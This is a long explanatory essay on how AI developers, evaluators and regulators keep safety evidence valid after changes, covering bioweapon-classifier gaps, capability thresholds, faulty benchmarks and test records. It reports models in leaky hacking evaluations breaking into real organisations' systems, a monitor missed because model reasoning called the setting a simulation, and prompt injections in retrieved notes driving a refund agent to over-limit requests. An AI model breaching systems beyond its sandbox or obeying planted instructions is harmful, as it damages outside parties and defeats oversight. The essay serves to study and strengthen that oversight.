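The most serious correction in the August report concerned a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used classifiers to block conversations that could help somebody make a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not cover the platforms where outside contractors chat with models and rate their replies. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the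 blocking and the logs, so no alert could reveal the problem.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the messages people had sent during those months:

| Result | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attacks by testers | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the testers. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

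This is fairly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that from the testers' attacks, since it knows which were meant to be harmful. For example, if Sonnet 5 had flagged 378 of 400 such attacks, it would have missed 5.5% of them. Real attackers might be harder to spot because they would try to look innocent.

Anthropic revised its February rating for this risk from very low to low. The February rating was wrong because it assumed that a safeguard covered traffic it didn't. Nobody had changed the models, and repeating the biology tests would not have revealed the gap. A configuration record listing which safeguards ran on which platforms could have exposed it much earlier, provided somebody checked the record against the real settings.

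The policy requires Anthropic to keep to the safeguards it describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. Readers learned of the gap about four months after it had closed, which the rules allow but is a long delay for anyone who was relying on the February rating. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't yet know about were now more likely. It had also learned from an outsider that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

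Safeguards are also tested between reports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties it ran from April to September 2026, which paid outsiders for finding ways past the classifiers. Such tests can show that a classifier resists attack, but confirming that it is switched on everywhere takes a separate and much simpler check.

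### A threshold crossed on a forecast

Anthropic's policy also sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. In the second case, the doubling must plausibly come from automation, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

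METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this twice. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

For the second review, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range was 1.3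 to 3 times, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before it told investors this, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

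Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement applies if the company has met the threshold but no particular model has. The simplest solution would be to commission the review in that case too.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep pace. Pausing new releases doesn't reopen any finding about models already in use. The next Risk Report on those models is due by 14 February 2027.

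### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases reviews more on changes than on dates. The framework covers severe risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model, OpenAI reports on the model's capabilities and, if they are dangerous enough, on its safeguards.

The company must reassess the model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, means that these reports no longer reasonably apply. An update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable also requires an assessment. However, the framework sets no regular interval for reviewing released models, so a model that nobody changes could go unreviewed for years. These rules also would not have required a review of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, because they don't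 cover flattery as a risk.

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind commits to regularly testing its most powerful models and any that may show an exceptional rise in capability. It sets an *alert threshold* below each dangerous level, so that tests should flag a model before it reaches that level. The right threshold depends on how often the company tests. Suppose a test score of 80 points would be dangerous and scores rise by 3 points a month. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 71 if the company tests every three months, or 62 if it tests every six. If scores rise twice as fast, those limits fall to 62 and 44, so a company that keeps the old threshold could miss the danger even if it tests on schedule.

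### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model it had been using internally, which worked for long periods at a time, had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and then restored access with monitoring.

Short tests can miss failures in long tasks for two reasons. One is simply that they cover too little time. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in every 500 hours of work on average, and testers give it 200 tasks of half an hour each. They observe it for 100 hours, so the chance that they see no failure is

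e^(−100/500) ≈ 82%

If staff then use it for 8,000 hours a week, they will see about 16 failures a week. Testers can reduce this problem by running more short tasks.

The other reason is that some failures occur only late in a task, for example after the model has lost track of an early instruction. If a failure never occurs in the first five hours, half-hour tests won't reveal it, however many the testers run. They need longer tasks, which cost more, so they can run fewer trials. Limited internal use can supply some of those hours, as long as the company can monitor the model and stop it.

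OpenAI can reuse the tests it built from the incidents as regression tests for later models. As with the retailer's injection attacks, it would also need withheld cases to check whether it had fixed the underlying problem. Monitoring after the restart is necessary too, because the first set of tests missed something.

Under Anthropic's policy, a similar failure would require an analysis within 30 days only if the company decided that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analysed. A list of incidents that always reopen a finding would be a useful addition to the policy.

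### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to such a list. Companies sign it voluntarily, but it is a way to show that they meet duties in the AI Act that are not voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models and sets out several kinds of review:

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| At trigger points it has defined in advance | Runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests |
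| When it has reason to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds | Updates the Model Report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Sends an updated Model Report to the EU's AI Office |
| At least every 12 months, or sooner if its framework may no longer be adequate | Assesses the framework itself and whether it has followed it |

The company can define the trigger points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access. It can also define them by changes in the model's tools or in the computing power the model uses to answer. The company must justify its choices in its framework. A lighter evaluation doesn't have to meet the full standards for model testing, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

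A *Model Report* explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. The Code gives examples of what should prompt an update to the report: a material change in the model's capabilities or in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods. The incident may involve a similar model from another company. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish updating the report before the changed version goes on the market.

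The company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will be released within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The first exception avoids pointless paperwork, but attackers may get better at misusing an unchanged model. The company then has to notice this and update the report anyway.

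The Code also requires more testing than Anthropic's policy does. A company must base an update to a Model Report on a full risk assessment, which includes evaluating the model. The company can choose the tests and doesn't have to repeat every old one, but reviewing last year's results would not be enough.

### Who decides that a trigger has fired

The main criticism of these rules is that the companies themselves decide when the rules apply. Anthropic judges whether a model is "significantly more capable", and OpenAI judges whether its earlier reports still reasonably apply. Both have commercial reasons to decide that no new review is needed. Even an honest company may notice a significant change too late. According to UA.News, Anthropic told investors that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise it in time in future. Rep. Casar's office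 complains that Anthropic began searching for incidents in its faulty evaluation environments only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

The companies can also change the rules. In July 2026, a week before the date that its August report describes, Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research. The threshold now isn't met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasonably argues that steady progress gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. But a trigger loses much of its value if the company can redefine it shortly before applying it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's review of the February rewrite, concludes that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can alter it at any time.

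Anthropic responds by publishing its reasoning and letting outsiders challenge it, which has led to some corrections. METR publicly disagreed with both reports. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and raised two of its risk ratings, including the one for misalignment, which went from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic would probably have published less if it only wanted to look safe.

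However, the reviewers still depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which was done for METR, or removed parts of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers worked only from its internal report. For the November review, METR had much more access, and Anthropic removed much from the published version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster, which would increase the risk.

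External review also comes late. METR published its November review 113 days after the date the August report describes. Such a review can correct a company's reasoning, but it can't replace a trigger that should have fired in July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. Anthropic's promised yearly outside check will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

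The European Code reduces this problem, but the company still makes the first judgement. The AI Office receives the company's Model Reports and can ask questions that an invited reviewer can't insist on. The companies could also add triggers that need little judgement, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, a confirmed safeguard failure lasting more than a week or any incident that leads them to pause a model. A reviewer would then need only a log of dates and events to see whether a reassessment was overdue.

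## When the test itself turns out to be faulty

Sometimes a result in the log of past tests turns out to be unreliable because the test was flawed from the start, even though the system has not changed.

Suppose the retailer hired a testing company in January to attack its assistant. The testers tried 60 times to obtain a false refund and failed every time, so the retailer concluded that the attack success rate was probably below 5%. In September the testing company discovers that its copy of the refund tool was disconnected and would have recorded no refund whatever the assistant did, so the retailer now has no evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

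Many faults are only partial. If the system fails at rate p and the test detects each failure with probability d, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − pd)ⁿ, and the upper bound on p rises from about 3/n to about 3/(nd). A test that detects half of all failures therefore doubles the retailer's bound from 5% to 10%. If the fault affected only 20 of the 60 trials, the retailer can discard those and calculate a bound of 7.2% from the other 40, but only if somebody recorded which trials were affected.

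### Searching old test runs

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies had to search their old tests for a fault of this kind. A misconfiguration had connected test environments that should have been sealed to the internet, and models doing hacking exercises got into the systems of real organisations. The models belonged to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all used environments from the testing firm Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

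Anthropic has described its search in the most detail. The July dates below come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate failure in one of its own test environments |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its old test runs and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
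| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports an incident in an Irregular environment, according to ComplexDiscovery |
| August | Anthropic finds a fourth incident, from January |

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs. Anthropic could find them because it generally stores test transcripts, which record the model's reasoning and actions. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

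Storing everything matters when a fault is this rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. The four incidents now known involved seven runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of those runs, and a 10% sample a 52% chance. Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident known at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

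The first search missed the January run because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious.

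Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the wider search. By the formula for clean trials, four successes out of four are compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Transcripts can also be misleading evidence. Anthropic tried new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the first three incidents. The monitors would have missed one because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation. A network traffic log recorded outside the model would have shown the connection regardless of what the model wrote.

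### One fault or several

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, is much less detailed. It traces the disclosures by the firm's customers to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. The firm says it disabled that test, reviewed the logs and took the steps needed to notify the affected parties. It adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

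However, Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both accounts could be right if the scenarios shared network settings. In that case, a customer who searched old results for only one scenario could miss runs of the others, but a search by network settings would find them all.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of the people responsible for fixing the problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also noticed that Irregular offered three explanations for why a fictional company in a test shared its name with a real website: human oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that new websites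 appear after a test is written. Rechecking the names before each run would catch a new website, but might well miss an obscure one a second time.

### What the companies checked before testing again

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal tests. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations, none of which had led to a breach of systems outside the test environment. It then moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments and started using software that stops a run if the model unexpectedly gains internet access.

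Outside testers must now agree to a set of practices before they can test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. They should verify the configuration before every test, closely supervise the model while it looks for ways out of the environment, and confirm that each task has a solution. Irregular also plans to revalidate its environments before each run and to document each test's setup with its customers. It often has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations, so most of these checks will have to be automatic.

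These changes are sensible because the original fault was simple. Neither the testers nor the customer knew that the connection was open, and they could have found out by trying once to load a public web page from inside the environment.

### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

Checking that each task has a solution would also have improved several benchmarks, the published task sets that developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published it in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those they considered unfair.

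OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair problems had remained. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

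The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they are more common in this group than elsewhere. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The o3 model solved those consistently, so their tests must accept some solutions, but they could also accept wrong ones, a fault that an audit of failures is poorly suited to finding.

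After the audit, a company can't tell from an old total score how well its model did on the 418 problems with no known fault. Suppose the model once solved 400 of 500 problems, or 80%. If all 400 were among the 418, it solved 96% of those. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. If the 400 included 31 such problems, the model solved only 369 of the 418, or 88%. The company would need the result for each problem to work out the correct figure.

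OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen some solutions in training because the problems and their fixes are public. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Such exposure raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them, and the two errors may not cancel out.

#### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it a few months later. This time it started from every task in the public set instead of only those that a model had failed, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two groups then examined these separately:

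| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June. These percentages describe the whole public set, but any task the filter did not flag was counted as sound.

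Models can pass tasks that have been judged broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, about 587. Even if they passed every sound task, at least 56 of those passes were on tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these may be false passes, because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

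People make mistakes in such reviews as well. In a separate check of its training environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use.

#### A corrected answer key

The research organisation Epoch AI chose to repair FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, instead of abandoning it. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that human review would follow. The early warning let anyone relying on a FrontierMath score treat it with caution while Epoch checked the problems.

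A month later Epoch released a second version. It had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

This is reassuring if a company uses the benchmark to choose between two models, but less so if it compares a score with a fixed limit. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model can solve 70%, but 30% of the tests reject every correct answer. If the broken tests are spread evenly across the tasks it can and cannot solve, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model is well below the limit. Ranking the models would not reveal the error, because the same broken tests could lower every model's score.

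### What a test record must contain

When somebody discovers a faulty test, the organisation has to find every result it affected. Each field in a record should make that search possible:

| Field | What a later searcher can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Which system the result describes | One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
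| Test version | Whether the run used the faulty tasks | FrontierMath scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable |
| Environment | Whether the run used the faulty setup | Three companies used Irregular's environments |
| Network settings | Whether the system could reach the internet | The models' instructions said that it couldn't |
| Grader | Whether a correct answer would have passed | Some SWE-bench tests required an unstated function name |
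| Raw logs | What happened in each run and on each task | Anthropic's transcripts |
| Date | Whether the run came before the repair | Runs from January to July |
| Owner | Who can explain the run and act on the finding | The team that runs a test may not manage its environment |

The record should include both the intended network setting and the setting found by a check at the start of the run. In the summer of 2026, a record of only the intended setting would have listed every affected run as sealed. The record should also describe the grader in as much detail as the model being tested. If a language model grades the answers, the record should give its version and instructions, because replacing the grader can change a score even when the system under test stays the same.

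Raw logs are the most useful field because investigators can use them to answer questions nobody thought of at the time. Investigators can also use them to correct the other fields, as when Anthropic looked for web addresses in runs that should have had no internet access. The short fields are still worth having because a search by environment takes seconds and doesn't depend on an AI agent choosing the right transcripts.

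### Log formats and signed records

Some software already records much of this. Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log of each run with the task and its version, the model and its settings, the version of the code, the time, the scoring method and every message. The log also identifies the configuration of the isolated environment. A tester would have to add any measured check of internet access and the name of the person responsible.

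Official guidance on reporting is meant instead to help readers interpret a result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to publish a test's aim and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It suggests withholding attack methods and part of the test set. It doesn't list network settings or say how long to keep logs, which matter more if the test later turns out to be faulty. Epoch comes closer to meeting that need for FrontierMath by publishing its prompt, the versions of the mathematical software available to the model, a list of corrections and full logs for the public questions.

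A digital signature can protect a record against later changes. The tester's software computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if even one character is altered, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is the one the tester signed. The software industry has a format for this, in-toto, which includes a signed statement for test results. The statement identifies the tested program by its hash and lists which tests passed and failed.

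A customer who rents a model can't compute a hash of it, because the supplier holds the weights, so the record has to rely on the supplier's version name. A signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but not that the record was right. In the summer of 2026, a tester could have honestly signed "no internet access" and been wrong. Signatures also don't prevent a tester from deleting bad results, though numbering the runs in sequence would make a gap visible.

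### A right to hear about later faults

Even a perfect record is little help to a customer if the testing company keeps it and doesn't tell the customer about the fault. In August, The Record asked Irregular whether any clients besides the three known companies had been affected, and the firm declined to give details.

A commentary in SC Media proposes that testing contracts give customers three rights. The first is to receive a dated record of each run. The second is to be told of any serious fault in an environment their tests had used, even if the testing company found it while working for someone else. The third is to ask the company to check all their past runs against the faulty setup and report which ones the fault affected. The second right would be the biggest change, because contracts usually require notice only of problems in the customer's own project.

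A useful notice to the retailer would list its 60 refund trials, say that the tool was disconnected in all of them, and explain what the company had checked and what it still didn't know. The retailer could then limit refunds and order a new test the same day.

Storage probably costs little. If each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts took up 100 kilobytes and storage cost $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping them all would cost about $960 a month. If they were long tasks that took up 10 megabytes each, it would cost about $96,000 a month. Searching them may cost more. At 25,000 tokens per transcript and $1 per million tokens, having a model read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost about $230,000, and reading all 481 million would cost about $12 million. A contract should therefore specify how long the company keeps its logs. If Anthropic had deleted them after six months, it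 would have lost the January run before anybody looked for it.

Confidentiality is harder because a testing company may work for competitors, and a notice about a fault could reveal what another customer was testing. The company can avoid most of this risk by sending each customer only that customer's run numbers and a description of the fault. Logs are more sensitive because they may contain attack methods or outsiders' data. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends that companies agree before an incident on how to share transcripts, since negotiating afterwards would delay the investigation.

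Liability may be the main reason for testing companies to resist giving notice of a fault. Such a notice is close to an admission, and a customer could use it to demand a refund or damages. The legal position after the incidents of 2026 is also unclear. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. It adds that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. To reduce the risk, a contract could state that a notice does not admit fault and limit the remedy to a free repeat of the test. This limit should cover only the customer's loss, because outsiders whose systems a test damaged never agreed to it.

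The right also gives a testing company a reason not to look for faults, since it has to report only those it finds. The contract should therefore require checks before each run and treat a failed or missing check as a reportable fault. It should not rely on the word "serious" alone, because that would let the company decide whether to tell anyone. A difference between the intended and measured network settings, or a grader that rejects a known correct answer, would be a clearer trigger.

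## Recording the evidence: a worked register for a refund agent

Even with good records of past tests, a company has to work out which results it can still rely on after a change. Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposes a register for this purpose in his November 2026 preprint on R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design). His example is a customer-support agent that can pay refunds, much like the retailer's assistant. He invented the agent and all its test results, and nobody has validated any part of the method. The register exists only as a specification and a short script that reproduces the example's arithmetic.

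### The agent and its claims

The agent answers questions about policy, reads the account of the customer who has logged in, and starts refunds up to a set limit. Srivastava makes four claims about it and fixes a pass mark for each before testing:

| Claim | Pass mark | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a retrieved note can't override the refund policy | No violations | 3 of 20 planted notes produced an over-limit refund request | Refuted |
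| A server check blocks over-limit refunds, whatever the model writes | Upper bound of 10% | 0 of 25 forced attempts got through, and later 0 of 60 | Unresolved, then supported |
| No unauthorised refund is ever completed | No violations | No evidence from realistic use | Unresolved |
| Customers see only their own account data | Upper bound of 10% | 0 of 60 forced attempts got through | Supported |

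"Unresolved" means the evidence is too weak to decide, and the rules don't allow anyone to treat it as "safe". The three successful notes were prompt injections. A tester who read only the agent's replies could have missed them, because the agent may write the customer a sensible answer while sending a bad request to the payment system.

The server check doesn't stop the model from making such requests, but it stops them from costing money. For harm that starts with a failure,

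expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average harm

In another invented comparison, an agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. A server check cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The remaining harms average 70 units, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session, although the model fails as often as before.

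### One entry, field by field

An entry in the Evidence Validity Register links a test result to a claim and records when the result stops supporting that claim. The entry below is for the server check. Its test counts, bound, dependencies and pilot come from Srivastava, and the other details are illustrative.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the evidence supports | A server check blocks over-limit refunds, whatever the model writes |
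| Test | What the testers did, and where the logs are | 60 over-limit requests forced through a sandbox payment gateway; none completed |
| Configuration record | Exact versions of everything in use | Model 4.1, prompt 17, refund tool 2.3, authorisation service 1.0 |
| Conditions | The circumstances of the test | Normal load, all services running |
| Date | When the test took place | 1 March 2027 |
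| Owner | Who keeps the entry up to date | The head of payment testing |
| Uncertainty | How bad the true rate could be | Upper 95% bound of 6.0% |
| Review date | When somebody must check that the entry still holds | 31 March 2027 |
| Expiry | When the evidence stops counting | 30 May 2027 |
| Invalidation triggers | Events that end its validity early | An over-limit refund is completed |
| Reassessment | What to do after a trigger | An independent team repeats the 60 attempts |
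| Dependencies | Components that could affect the result, and how strongly | Model and authorisation service: critical. Prompt: relevant |
| Authorisation | Decisions that rely on the entry | A pilot on 5% of customer tickets |

If the review date passes without a review, the claim keeps its status until a stated deadline for a new test, but nobody can use it to justify giving the agent more authority. The claim becomes unresolved on its expiry date.

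An authorisation also can't outlast the evidence behind it. Suppose a manager renews the pilot on 1 April and the company allows authorisations of up to 90 days. The renewal would normally run to 30 June, but this entry limits it to 30 May unless somebody repeats the test before then.

Outside auditors may be unable to check some of these fields. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system from those who can also inspect the model's internals or the company's code and documents. An auditor who can only query the agent cannot verify the configuration record.

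### Twenty-five clean attempts, then sixty

The pass mark for the server check allows at most 10% of forced over-limit requests to succeed. Srivastava counts the claim as supported only if the upper end of the 95% interval is no higher than that. After n attempts without a breach, the upper end is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 25 attempts this is 0.137, so the claim is unresolved even though nothing went wrong. For 60 attempts it is 0.060, and the claim is supported.

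This two-sided version needs 36 clean attempts to meet the 10% limit, while the one-sided version needs 29. A team with 30 clean attempts could report either status, so it should choose both the formula and the limit in advance.

The team that built the agent ran the 25 attempts, then added an independent authorisation service. Reviewers from outside the team ran the 60 attempts on the changed system, so the two sets can't be pooled.

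A 10% limit is also very lenient for a system that pays out money. Srivastava set it for a small pilot in which people still approve refunds, and says a general release would need a far lower limit. Meeting a 1% limit would take 368 clean attempts with the two-sided formula.

The formula fits a server check less well than it fits a language model. Ordinary software usually treats identical requests identically, so 60 copies of one request test little more than one would. The attempts should include amounts just above the limit, foreign currencies, simultaneous requests, and requests sent while part of the system is down, since Srivastava wants controls tested under outages and heavy load.

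After the 60 attempts, the agent gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets rather than a full release, because there is still no evidence for the claim that no unauthorised refund is ever completed.

### What a change does to old evidence

When a component changes, the register uses the size of the change and the declared dependency to decide what happens to each piece of evidence:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
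|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but not any new decision. "Invalid" means that the evidence can't support the existing authorisation or any new decision.

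Srivastava applies the table to four changes and four pieces of evidence:

| Change | Over-limit refunds | Monitoring drill | Account data | Detection speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, patch | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Account-data check, minor | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Model, minor | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
| Model, major | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

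A company that reran everything after every change would run 16 tests. A company using the register would run four and have a person review two more results. The saving is only an illustration, because Srivastava chose the dependencies to reproduce this table.

After the major model change, the evidence from the 60 attempts is invalid and the claim about the server check is unresolved again. The register only records this problem, so the person who authorised the pilot must then review that decision. She has little reason to let the pilot continue, since it relied on the server check to contain the attacks that still get past the model.

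However, it isn't obvious that this evidence should depend on the model. The claim is that the check works whatever the model writes, and the testers forced the requests through the gateway. A new model can't change how the gateway treats a given request. It might send kinds of request that nobody tested, such as one large refund split into several small ones, but that is a reason for a review, which is what the table would have required if the team had declared the model peripheral. One person's judgement about a dependency can therefore determine whether a pilot is interrupted.

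The pilot's authorisation has its own list of triggers, and the authorisation ends when there is a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service. A minor model update would therefore end the pilot, even though the register requires only a retest. A company that uses both should say which takes priority.

### Intervals that depend on the harm

Srivastava also sets calendar intervals in four tiers:

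| Tier | Automated check | Review by a person | Test of controls | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Every three months | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Every three months | Every six months | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

These are illustrative defaults that aren't based on data, and each organisation is supposed to set and justify its own. The tiers rely on ranked judgements rather than a formula based on the costs of testing and delay. A serious possible harm belongs in T1 if the controls are poorly tested, the evidence is stale, or the harm might occur before anyone noticed. For an irreversible harm, such as showing one customer's data to another, good controls and current evidence can lower the tier to T2 but no further.

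The best feature of these rules is that neglect leads to more testing. If a team lets the evidence about a serious harm go stale, that harm moves up to T1. A company that can't afford all the required work must give a governance committee a list of what it has left out, and can't move items to a lower tier to reduce the work. The company also reserves part of its budget for random audits, which may find problems that the tiers missed.

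Srivastava expects this allocation to prevent more harm than one based on how often failures occur, but he presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Dependencies that nobody declared

The register tracks only the dependencies that someone has declared. Suppose the refund limit is $100 and the payment gateway takes amounts in cents, so the server check blocks any number above 10,000. The gateway's supplier then switches to dollars. A request for 5,000, which used to mean $50, still passes the check but now pays out $5,000. The entry for the server check lists the model, the authorisation service and the prompt as dependencies, but not the gateway, so the register shows no effect on the check.

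Srivastava's answer covers only part of this problem. Under his rule, an entry that declares no dependencies must be retested after any change larger than a patch. He calls undeclared dependencies a defect of the record, but an entry that lists three dependencies and omits a fourth looks complete. The pilot's authorisation ends when any tool has a new version, so the change might still be caught, but only if somebody counts the gateway as a tool and notices the update.

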